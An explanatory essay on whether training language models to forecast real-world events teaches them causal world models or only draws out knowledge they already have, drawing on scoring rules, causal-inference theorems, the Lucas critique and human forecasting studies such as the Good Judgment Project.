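# Does learning to predict real-world events build general world models?

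## The two views and the terms they need

Event forecasting means giving probabilities for discrete real-world events, such as a court ruling, a cabinet appointment or a ceasefire, using research and judgement rather than numerical series alone. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do this. Developers can train them to do it better by having them forecast events whose outcomes the developers already know and rewarding accurate probabilities. Models do improve under this training, but it is much less clear whether they improve because they have learned more about how politics, economies and technology work.

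Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a model called OpenForecaster on questions drawn from the news. One of their sample questions is who Ukraine's parliament will confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025, and the answer was Yulia Svyrydenko. Suppose a model predicts somebody else before training and predicts Svyrydenko with 60% confidence afterwards.

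The learning view is that thousands of other appointments, votes and resignations have taught the model how a president and a parliamentary majority settle on a candidate, and it derives the name from that. The elicitation view is that the model already had the knowledge from the text in its original training, and has only become better at picking out the relevant sentence in a news article, committing to a name, and attaching a probability that matches how often it is right. AI researchers use "elicitation" to mean drawing out abilities that a model already has. Both views can be partly true of the same model, so the useful question is how much of a given improvement each one explains.

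### Pretraining, forecasting training and retrieval

A language model starts as a neural network whose weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, are random. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes next-token pretraining, the procedure that makes the network useful. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its penalty is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is one bit if that probability was one half, and three bits if it was one eighth. The average penalty is the pretraining loss, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower it. The loss is also the number of bits per token that a computer would need to store the text with the network's help, which is why people in the field talk about prediction and compression as the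 same thing. Perplexity, another common term, is the loss on an exponential scale.

Pretraining is therefore already a kind of probability forecasting, in which the events are tokens. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants. In this stage, the model instead makes attempts, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

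Forecasting training belongs to this later stage. A model's training text contains nothing after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff, so developers can train the model to predict later events whose outcomes they already know. Chandak and colleagues used other language models to turn roughly 250,000 news articles into about 52,000 questions with known answers. In each round of training, the model receives a question and samples several answers, each with its own reasoning, a final name and a probability. The training program computes a reward for each answer by comparing it with the real outcome, then updates the weights so that answers with above-average rewards for that question become more likely. The base model is the model before forecasting training, even if it had already gone through other kinds of reinforcement learning.

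The outcome affects the model's weights only through a score for each attempt. The model doesn't train on text describing the outcome, whereas in pretraining it learns from every word of an article.

Retrieval means finding documents and placing them in the model's input. Chandak and colleagues split a million news articles into chunks of 512 tokens and gave the model the five chunks most relevant to each question, using only articles published at least a month before the question resolved. Retrieval alone raised accuracy by 9 to 18% across the models they tried. That is a large effect for a method that leaves the weights unchanged, and it makes a forecaster's improvement harder to attribute, because the cause may be better articles rather than anything the model learned.

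### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no event it is the squared distance between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. (Some authors add the squared error on "no" as well, which doubles every figure.)

Take an event that happens 60% of the time. A forecaster who gives 0.9 scores 0.01 when it happens and 0.81 when it does not, for an expected score of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. A forecaster who gives 0.6 expects 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Even a shrug of 0.5 expects 0.25, so the confident forecaster, who leans the right way, does worse than somebody who does not lean at all. In general, if the true probability is *p* and the stated one is *q*, the expected score is

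*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. A score that makes reporting one's true probability the best policy is called a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining is also a proper scoring rule.

Questions that ask for a name need a variant of the scoring rule. In the version that Chandak and colleagues use, a model that gives an answer with probability *q* scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and −*q*² if it is wrong, so higher is better. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected score is 2*pq* − *q*². This peaks at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*², so the model can raise its expected score both by stating its confidence accurately and by finding an answer that is more likely to be right. But a right answer scores only 2*q* more than a wrong one. At 5% confidence the difference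 is 0.1, which gives the model little incentive to offer a name on a hard question. Chandak and colleagues therefore added a full point for any correct answer. Because that point does not depend on *q*, the expected score still peaks at *q* = *p*.

Suppose that in one training round the model samples four answers to the Ukrainian question: Svyrydenko at 60%, Svyrydenko at 30%, and two wrong names at 70% and 20%. The rewards are 1.84, 1.51, −0.49 and −0.04, which average about 0.7. The update makes both correct answers more likely, especially the one at 60%, but its largest effect is to make the wrong answer at 70% less likely. The procedure does not distinguish a correct answer based on insight into Ukrainian politics from one based on a sentence in the third retrieved article.

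A single score also blends two quite different virtues. In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how to pull them apart:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

To compute the terms, we group the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. It is zero if events given 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and is 0.25 if half of the events happen.

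The table applies this to a set of questions, half of which resolve "yes". Each forecaster sorts the questions into two equal piles, more likely and less likely.

| Probabilities given to the two piles | Share that happened in each | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 55% and 45% | 55% and 45% | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.2475 |
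| 70% and 30% | 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 90% and 10% | 70% and 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 90% and 10% | 90% and 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The forecaster in the top row is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it uses only the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. The 55/45 forecaster is barely more informative. The overconfident forecaster, who gives 90% and 10% where 70% and 30% would be right, has real information but loses its whole advantage by exaggerating. Correcting the exaggeration improves its score from 0.25 to 0.21 without teaching it anything about the world.

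Getting from 0.21 to 0.09 also requires the forecaster to sort the questions better. Better documents could do that, as could longer reasoning over facts the model already had or a better grasp of how the events come about. A gain in resolution therefore does not establish the learning view, though a gain that consists entirely of calibration counts against it. When a question asks for a name, the event being forecast is "my answer is right", so the uncertainty term changes as the model becomes more accurate, and it helps to look at accuracy separately.

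### Three things called a world model

A world model is an internal representation of how a system's parts affect one another, from which outcomes can be derived. Both views depend on whether a model has one. In practice, researchers use the term for at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The least demanding kind of world model is a summary of the past that suffices for prediction. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) takes a precise version of this idea from computational mechanics. Two histories belong to the same group if they lead to the same predictions under every future input. The causal state is the smallest summary that distinguishes all such groups, and it can be much less detailed than the system that produced the data. To predict a lamp that switches between red and green every minute, a model needs the current colour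 and the time since the last change, but not the wiring. The paper concludes that once a model predicts almost optimally, making it bigger creates no pressure for it to represent distinctions that the causal state leaves out. The remedy is to change the task so that those distinctions matter.

A causal world model also gives the right answer under interventions. A conditional forecast is the probability of Y given that X is observed, and an interventional forecast is the probability of Y if somebody brings X about from outside, leaving everything else as it was. A leak in the Kyiv press that names a candidate raises the conditional forecast of her appointment, because leaks tend to come from people who know. Planting the same story would raise her chances far less. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing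 Award, describes something close to a causal world model. He calls it a transition model, meaning an agent's beliefs about what will happen if it takes each of its possible actions.

Finally, a simulator is a model that can be run forward step by step to produce whole sequences of events. This is the oldest of the three uses of the term in modern AI. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) traces it to David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed in 2018 that an agent could learn a simulator of its surroundings and plan inside it. The term has since spread to video generators and interactive games. A simulator can be convincing and still be wrong about causes if it was trained only on events that ran their usual course. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) instead classifies world models by the kind of representation they use, and contrasts this with a classification by function into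 renderers, simulators and planners.

Language models can simulate small worlds, and the results partly support both views. The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* reports an experiment in which models predicted the next state of a text environment after an agent's action. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given three examples and no special training, was right 77% of the time in a simulated household. Two much smaller models exceeded 99% there after training on recorded interactions, though they reached only about 70% in a set of narrative puzzles. So pretraining had already provided much of the ability to predict what actions would do, and training on their results added to it. But that training showed the models the full result of every action, whereas forecasting training gives them a score after the outcome is known.

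### The case for each view

The learning view starts from the fact that what people write can differ from what happens. If every analyst in June expects the wrong candidate to win, a model pretraining on June's articles lowers its loss by reproducing their mistake. Forecasting training scores a model against the July result, so the same mistake lowers its reward. The model can't recall events after the cutoff, and shortcuts should stop working over tens of thousands of questions on unrelated subjects. The best remaining way to earn reward should then be to work out what produces the events.

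Sutton states that gap most sharply. Patel suggested to him that a system able to imitate the whole internet must have built a world model. Sutton replied that language models imitate people, who do have world models. He said these systems can predict what a person would say, but "they don't have the ability to predict what will happen." He also told Patel that someone who predicts an event then sees what happens, which provides a ground truth that conversation lacks.

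Sutton's position only partly supports forecasting training, though. When Patel asked him whether pretrained models could be the starting point for learning from experience, he said no. He prefers an agent that acts, observes the consequences and keeps learning throughout its life. Forecasting training provides the ground truth he asks for, but the model can't affect the events it predicts, such as those in the Ukrainian parliament, and it stops learning when the training run ends.

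Chandak and colleagues end their paper with a conjecture. They write that a strong forecaster must reason about uncertainty, seek information efficiently and update its world model as a Bayesian would, shifting its beliefs by exactly as much as the evidence warrants. Training forecasting systems at larger scale, they add, "may lead to emergent improvements in such capabilities". This is milder than the full learning view, because the first two abilities are ones that forecasting training improves according to the elicitation view, and a system must already have a world model to update it. *Forecasting as a New Frontier of Intelligence*, a 2026 workshop at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, went further in its call for papers. Its organisers noted that forecasting is often seen as a "hallmark of sophisticated intelligence" that requires a system to internalise the patterns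 of changing environments, and proposed to explore it as a core capability of general-purpose AI. The call describes what they hope for and reports no experiment.

The classic statement of the elicitation view comes from an earlier interview Patel did with Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. Patel suggested that a system trained to imitate people could at best equal them. Sutskever answered that a system can predict the next token well enough only if it grasps the "underlying reality" that produced the token. He argued that to compress the statistical regularities in text, a model must capture whatever in the world produces them. Much of what produces them is people, so in his view a good enough predictor can also deduce people's thoughts, feelings and ideas, and can even extrapolate to how a person wiser than any in the data would act. He expected this extrapolation to work "to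 a pretty decent degree" but not indefinitely.

Sutskever was not discussing forecasting training, but *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) supplies a link to it. Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. If that is right, forecasting training is another way of harnessing it. The corpus contains analysts' guesses, but it is also full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. A model that has read what the analysts expected in June has usually also read how events turned out in other Junes.

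Arithmetic also supports this view. A yes-or-no outcome that the model put at 50% carries one bit of information. Even if each of 50,000 outcomes were a name the model had given a 1% chance, the whole set would carry only about 330,000 bits, or about 40 kilobytes, while a pretraining corpus contains trillions of tokens. That is far too little to teach a model from scratch how the world's economies work, but plenty to teach it a few general habits, such as trusting the status quo or discounting official deadlines. A defender of the learning view can fairly say that some such habits amount to a better model of the world.

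The record of Pachocki's own company, OpenAI, is evidence against his view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's published curve shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training. He concludes that pretraining loss misses "at least half the picture". This shows that later training can make a model far more capable, but it doesn't settle the point in dispute, which is whether the model gained knowledge or became better at using what it already had.

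Both camps hold that learning to predict something well forces a system to represent it. They disagree about which task does this. One camp thinks predicting text already teaches a model most of what there is to learn, while the other thinks predicting outcomes requires distinctions that a model can ignore when predicting text. The causal state limits both arguments in the same way, because a predictor needs to represent only as much of the world as its task requires. For many forecasting questions, a base rate and a recent headline may be enough.

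### What each view predicts

The views come apart most clearly in three places.

| | Learning view | Elicitation view |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new domains | Resolution improves even on subjects absent from the training questions, with the same documents in front of the model | Calibration carries over to new subjects; with the same documents, resolution changes little |
| Interventional questions | The trained model beats its base model on what would follow from an action, including cases where the usual correlation misleads | The trained model does about as well as its base model, apart from better-judged confidence |
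| Internal representations | Variables that matter to the outcome become readable inside the network, or more accurate, after training | The same variables were readable before training, and only their effect on the answer changes |

The last row refers to probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to predict a quantity, such as a piece's position on a game board, from a network's internal activity.

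Each test needs a control. A fair comparison on new domains must give both models the same retrieved articles, or better searching will be mistaken for better understanding. It should also give the base model the same room to reason. Interventional questions about real politics seldom have known answers, because we can't observe what would have happened under a different prime minister. A probe may also read a variable that the network never uses.

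Chandak and colleagues hope that AI forecasters will improve policy making, corporate planning and financial risk management. People who worry about the pace of AI also have reason to want such tools, since better forecasts would help governments make better decisions. If the elicitation view is right, developers can build them without adding much to what models know, though a system that searches well and can judge its own reliability is also more capable at other work. If the learning view is right, every effort to build a better forecaster for public use also speeds up general AI capability. Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, but that measure would miss these gains when they come from reinforcement learning, which, as Kaplan notes, does not affect pretraining loss.

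## When accurate prediction requires a causal model

In many situations, a model can forecast well for a long time without knowing what causes what, contrary to the learning view. An example with invented numbers shows how.

### Two worlds, one set of forecasts

Suppose the economy is bad with probability 0.5 in the year before an election. The opposition wins with probability 0.8 if the economy is bad and 0.3 if it is good. Whoever wins, a recession follows with probability 0.6 if the economy was bad and 0.2 if it was good.

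The opposition then wins 55% of the time. Victory and recession occur together with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.27, so the probability of a recession given an opposition victory is 0.27 / 0.55, or about 0.49. The same calculation for an opposition defeat gives 0.13 / 0.45, or about 0.29. A recession is more likely given an opposition victory because the economy is usually bad when the opposition wins.

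Now suppose somebody rigs the count so that the opposition wins. The economy is as likely to be bad as before, so the probability of a recession is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. Rigging the count the other way also gives 0.40. The election result has no effect on the probability of a recession, although the two conditional forecasts are 20 points apart.

The same record could come from a world where the election depends on something unrelated to the economy, such as the televised debates, and the opposition still wins 55% of the time. In that world, the opposition's spending cuts cause a recession with probability 0.49 if it wins, and the government's policies lead to one with probability 0.29 if it stays in power. Every combination of election result and economic outcome is exactly as likely as before, but rigging the election now changes the risk of recession.

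| Probability of a recession | Economy-driven world | Policy-driven world |
|---|---|---|
| The opposition wins | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| The opposition loses | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Somebody makes the opposition win | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Somebody makes the opposition lose | 0.40 | 0.29 |

If we ask a forecaster only about victories and recessions, knowing which world it is in does not help, because the best forecasts are the same in each. Once the election result is known, the best expected Brier score for the recession is 0.23 in each world. Data from a million more elections would not help the forecaster tell which world it is in.

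Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, illustrates this problem with the American midterm elections. If tariffs and a war raise prices, voters may turn to the Democrats, and the bad economy may then last into the following year. A forecaster would be right to expect a weaker economy if the Democrats win, but that forecast doesn't show whether voting for them does any harm. Forecasting researchers suggested to Alexander that conditioning on more variables would fix this. It does in the economy-driven world, because once the forecaster knows the state of the economy, the winner makes no difference to the forecast, and averaging over good and bad economies gives the correct 0.40. An AI forecaster could do this with ten yes-or-no variables, which have 1,024 combinations.

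But somebody has to choose which variables to condition on. Conditioning on the state of the economy before the election removes a false effect. If the new government's policies cause the recession, though, conditioning on its budget would remove a real effect, because the victory causes the recession through the budget. Dates can rule out some causal links, since an election can't cause the previous year's slump, but they can't rule out a common cause that nobody listed.

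*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that the difficulty is general. It uses Judea Pearl's three levels of question: seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing corresponds to conditional forecasts and doing to interventional ones. Imagining covers questions such as whether a recession that followed an opposition victory would have come if the opposition had lost. The paper's causal hierarchy theorem states that in almost every system, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the next level open. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for any system one can construct another that has the same observed probabilities but in which some intervention has a different effect.

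The errors can be large. In one example, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet if everybody took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug helps only patients with a natural resistance to the disease, and doctors give it mostly to them. In another example, treatment and recovery are uncorrelated, although treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

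Bareinboim and colleagues stress that observations can still answer causal questions when combined with assumptions, such as a partial diagram of what affects what. A language model has also read reports of randomised trials, so pretraining gives it some information about the effects of interventions. But rewarding a model for predicting what it only observes can't supply the missing causal information, however many questions developers add.

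### The theorem on the other side

The best argument for the learning view is that predicting well in a changing world can require a causal model. In the economy-driven world, a forecaster who gives a probability of 0.49 after every opposition victory does well until someone starts rigging elections. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that keeps doing well through enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model of its environment.

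They describe the environment as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each value of a variable given its direct causes. The network includes every common cause, though the agent need not observe them all. The agent sees some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility, which is a number measuring how well the decision turned out. The proof needs two assumptions about this setup:

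- The agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine the utility. Prediction tasks qualify, because a forecast of a recession doesn't normally cause or prevent one.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves. If one answer were best in every possible environment, the agent would have no reason to learn about its own.

Regret is the expected utility that an agent loses compared with the best possible decision rule. The theorem requires regret to be at most some bound δ in every changed environment. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain.

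If δ is zero, the agent's decisions determine the whole causal network behind the utility, both the arrows and the probabilities. This holds for almost all environments; the exceptions have finely balanced numbers. If δ is small, the decisions determine an approximate network that lacks some weak causal links and whose errors shrink in proportion to δ. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

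The proof recovers the causal network from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent bets on "recession" or "no recession" and wins one point if it is right. An observer sets up a lottery that makes the opposition win with probability *q* and otherwise causes a recession directly. The agent bets against a recession at *q* = 1 and on one at *q* = 0. It switches its bet at some value of *q* in between, where the probability of a recession must be exactly one half.

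In the economy-driven world, that probability is 0.40*q* + (1 − *q*), so the agent switches at *q* = 0.83. In the policy-driven world, it is 0.49*q* + (1 − *q*), so the agent switches at *q* = 0.98. The observer can therefore calculate the interventional forecast from the switching point. If the lottery makes the opposition lose instead, the switching point stays at 0.83 in the economy-driven world but falls to 0.70 in the policy-driven one. If the switching point depends on who wins, there is a causal path from the election to the recession. For larger networks, the proof isolates one variable at a time, working back from the utility to its more distant causes.

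The theorem shows that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model, even if nothing inside the agent looks like a diagram.

The theorem's demanding assumption is that the agent can cope with every "local intervention" on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing its value or reversing it. A yes-or-no variable can be left alone, fixed at yes, fixed at no or reversed, so ten of them allow 4¹⁰ combinations, more than a million. The agent must also cope with random choices among these combinations, and with losing some of its usual information. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent which copes with fewer changes still has partial causal knowledge, but their theorem doesn't establish how much.

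### Whether real event questions qualify

Event forecasting satisfies both assumptions about the setup reasonably well, but few of the changes it covers are local interventions. When governments fall, central banks adopt new targets or wars begin, the people behind these events are usually responding to circumstances. A central bank raises interest rates when it expects inflation, for example, so what follows a rate rise reflects both the rise and whatever prompted it. A leader's sudden death is closer to what the theorem requires, but such events are rare and nobody can repeat them with the other circumstances varied. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) notes the same gap in the data for numerical forecasting, and this gap is why tests such as *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) use simulated worlds.

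*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that proofs of this kind give the agent a label for the task or environment it is in. A forecasting model instead has to work out from the news that an old pattern has ended. Richens and Everitt reply that unannounced changes are harder to handle, so they require at least the knowledge that announced changes do. That is correct for an agent that succeeds, but a model in training can do badly for a few months after each change and still earn a good average reward.

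The questions are mostly short-term, partly because developers need to know the outcomes already. Ten-year questions would require a model whose knowledge cutoff was a decade ago. Benchmarks have short horizons too. *SocietyBench* (2026), for example, scores date predictions only for events within 90 days of the cutoff. Most governments, laws and trends survive 90 days, so a forecaster can often be right by assuming that they will.

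Even when a change occurs, a causal mistake worsens the expected Brier score only slightly. The increase, called regret, is the squared gap between the stated and the true probability. A forecaster in the economy-driven world who says 0.49 after a rigged opposition victory, when the true probability is 0.40, has a regret of 0.008 on a question whose best expected score is 0.24. If one question in twenty produced such a mistake, the average regret would be 0.0004. The theorem's proportional guarantee relies on the agent choosing from a finite set of decisions. For a forecaster who can state any probability, a regret bound of 0.01 still allows errors of 0.1.

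### The Lucas critique

By the 1970s, economists had built large statistical models that forecast output and inflation quite well a few quarters ahead, and they used the same models to advise governments on policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) praised the forecasts but argued that their accuracy was no evidence that the policy advice was sound. The equations summarised the decisions of households and firms, which depended on what policy people expected. A new policy would therefore change both the decisions and the equations that summarised them.

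His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed relation between higher inflation and lower unemployment. In his version, which uses output instead of unemployment, a firm sees the price of its own product at once but can only estimate the general price level. When all prices rise faster than expected, each firm partly mistakes this for stronger demand for its product and produces more. Output therefore exceeds its trend by some multiple of *unexpected* inflation.

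Suppose the multiple is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. A year of 4% inflation then puts output 1% above trend. As long as expectations stay at 2%, an analyst who relates output to inflation will find a stable pattern and forecast well from it. A government that assumes the pattern will always hold might choose 4% inflation permanently, hoping for 1% more output every year. But people will come to expect 4%, and the extra output will disappear.

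Lucas also looked at a tax credit for business investment. The standard forecasts assumed that firms would treat the credit as permanent. He calculated that if the credit was typically off for five years and then on for one, introducing it would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as those forecasts predicted, because firms would hurry to buy equipment while it lasted.

This offers some support for the learning view. A forecaster who understands expectations stays accurate after the policy changes, unlike one who keeps using the old Phillips curve. Lucas himself thought economists could predict the response to a clearly announced new rule if they estimated how behaviour varies with policy.

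However, when their recent predictions had all been too high, the forecasters he described simply lowered the constant in the equation by the average error. This kept short-term forecasts accurate without explaining why the relation had moved. It failed mainly at sudden breaks, such as a tax surcharge that everybody knows to be temporary. A language model that retrieves this month's inflation figures can make much the same correction, so good retrieval makes learning causes less necessary for accurate prediction.

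Event questions also often ask what powerful people will decide rather than what effects those decisions will have. *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, a later paper in the debate Lucas started, proposes modelling policymakers' choices explicitly. It notes that this can improve forecasts while drawing attention away from the effects of policy. For example, a model can learn to predict a central bank's next move from the bank's habits and speeches without learning much about how interest rates affect the economy.

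### What would push a forecaster towards causes

Training would need to include shifts that break old correlations, with questions soon after each shift, before new data let the forecaster readjust. It would also need many different shifts, since a forecaster can learn a single one as an exception. Proponents of the learning view tend to overlook pretraining's advantage here. A corpus that covers the inflation of the 1970s, the collapse of the Soviet Union and several financial crises contains far more such shifts than a year or two of news questions. If models learn causes from these shifts, they may learn much of what they can before forecasting training starts.

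Longer horizons should also help a model learn how the world works, though the formal result is about agents that act. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent concerned only with the next step needs no world model. But if an agent can complete sequences of up to *n* sub-goals in an unchanging environment, its choices can be used to estimate the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*. For an action that works half the time and an agent that always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.7 with sequences of two sub-goals and at most 0.1 with sequences of 51.

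The parallel with forecasting is loose because a forecaster doesn't steer events through sub-goals. The answer to a ten-year question about an industry still depends on a chain of steps that a causal model could represent, but it may be so uncertain that nobody can improve much on the base rate.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, obtains a similar theorem from good performance on average, which is closer to what training rewards than a guarantee for every case. But the tasks in that theorem are bets on what follows from specified actions, and, as with the causal state, an agent need not learn distinctions that its tasks never test. Even perfect performance on those bets would generally not settle questions at the level of imagining. Varied questions make it harder to rely on rules that suit one subject, but ten thousand questions about elections, trials and product launches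 may still add little if the same correlations hold throughout. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can handle new goals in an unchanged environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but it needs that knowledge to cope with changed environments.

The hardest condition to arrange is that the model has no easier shortcut. It can earn a high reward by sensibly copying the expert opinions, market prices and official timetables in retrieved articles. Developers could withhold such articles, or favour questions on which the experts and the base rate turned out to be wrong, but choosing questions by their outcomes would teach the model to distrust experts more than it should. Shortcuts can also survive where nobody expects them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a model that predicted planetary orbits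 accurately, but its estimates of the forces implied a nonsensical law of gravity.

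## Human forecasters: what practice and training improved

People have made scored forecasts of political events for decades, and psychologists have tested ways to improve their forecasts. The forecasters were adults who already knew a lot about politics, as a pretrained language model may. Their record is a partial test of the two views because it can show whether they improved by learning more about the world or by using what they already knew more consistently.

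### Experts, theories and simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting predictions for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism, and by 2003 had collected more than 82,000 predictions on subjects inside and outside their fields. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. The Long Now Foundation (2007) gives a total of 28,000 forecasts for the same study, probably because it counts the three ratings for each question as one forecast.

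The experts did little better than well-informed amateurs. The interviewer in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* sums this up by saying that an attentive reader of the New York Times can at least compete with them. Collins notes in a review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, that simple rules, such as predicting no change, beat the experts, as did more complex statistical models. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the experts' overconfidence was the book's major finding.

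He also compared styles of thinking. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* describes a hedgehog as someone who analyses events through one coherent theory, and a fox as someone more flexible and tentative who combines many ideas. The foxes forecast significantly better. This is a problem for a simple version of the learning view, because the hedgehogs had the most explicit models of how the world works. Causal knowledge may still be useful, since a fox can hold several causal theories and use each to check the others. But the rules that beat both groups contained no theory of politics.

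### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a forecasting tournament among five university teams. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which won both of the first two years. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the experiments they ran during the tournament. They used 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

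Forecasters were randomly assigned to different kinds of training and ways of working. The more effective course, on probability, took about 45 minutes and taught general methods rather than facts about particular countries. Forecasters learned to look for a reference class (a set of similar past events that supplies a base rate), to average estimates from models, polls and experts, and to extrapolate trends. They also learned to watch for overconfidence and the habit of seeking only confirming evidence.

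Some forecasters worked alone, while others joined teams of up to 25 that shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. After the first year, the researchers called the 60 best performers superforecasters and put them into five elite teams.

The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month. Mellers and colleagues use the doubled version of the score, in which answering 50% to every yes-or-no question gives a score of 0.5.

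| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Individuals, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

In the middle period, 45 minutes of training lowered individuals' error by about 8% and teams' error by about 12%, which is a good result for such a short course. The improvement is not fully explained by trained people forecasting later or updating more often. The comparison may understate the effect, because some of the second year's "untrained" forecasters had taken a different course the year before.

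The superforecasters' first-week forecasts were about as accurate as those that ordinary individuals made in the last week. The cause of this advantage is harder to identify, because the researchers chose the superforecasters for past accuracy and grouped them together, and the superforecasters also worked much harder. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in the regular teams.

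Training improved both calibration and resolution, with stronger statistical evidence for resolution. People can improve their resolution without learning anything new about the events, so this result seems to favour the learning view but doesn't establish it.

### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) explains why with a game. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The table shows four forecasters over many rounds.

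| What the forecaster has to go on | Forecasts | Resolution | Brier score (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither toss | Always 25% | 0 | 0.188 |
| The first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| The first toss, and a false belief that the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 0% or 60% | 0.063 | 0.130 |
| The first toss, and an unrelated toss mistaken for the second | 0% or 100% | 0.021 | 0.250 |

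The false belief about the coin is a bias, which raises the forecasts on average. The unrelated toss adds noise, which is variation in the forecasts that has nothing to do with the outcome. The noisy forecaster has the same relevant information as the one who sees only the first toss, but does worse than someone who knows nothing. Teaching this forecaster to ignore the unrelated toss would triple the resolution without adding any information.

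To apply this to politics, Satopää and colleagues imagine adding up every signal, past or future, that bears on an event. The event happens if the total, *Z*\*, is positive. A forecaster sees some of these signals and some irrelevant ones, and forms an overall impression, *Z*. Three quantities describe how good that impression is:

- Bias is the average of *Z* minus the average of *Z*\*.
- Information is the covariance of *Z* with *Z*\*, which measures how far they move together. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is omniscience.
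- Noise is the variance of *Z* minus that covariance, or the movement in the impression that the truth doesn't account for.

The forecaster then reports the probability Φ(*Z* / √(1 − information)), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. The formula assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. If they did, they would correct for both, and their forecasts would look just like those of people with less information and no noise.

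Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to Good Judgment Project forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved, covering all four years of the tournament. They estimated one set of values for bias, information and noise for each group of forecasters. To measure how much each factor contributed to an improvement, they changed the factors one at a time from the weaker group's value to the stronger group's and recorded how much the expected Brier score fell at each step. The order of the steps affects the result, so they averaged over all six orders.

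The table shows how much each change reduced the Brier score, and what share of the reduction each component accounts for.

| Comparison | Reduction in Brier score | Noise | Bias | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for individuals | 7% | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Training, for teams | 12% | 82% | 7% | 11% |
| Trained individuals against trained teams | 18% | 45% | 34% | 21% |
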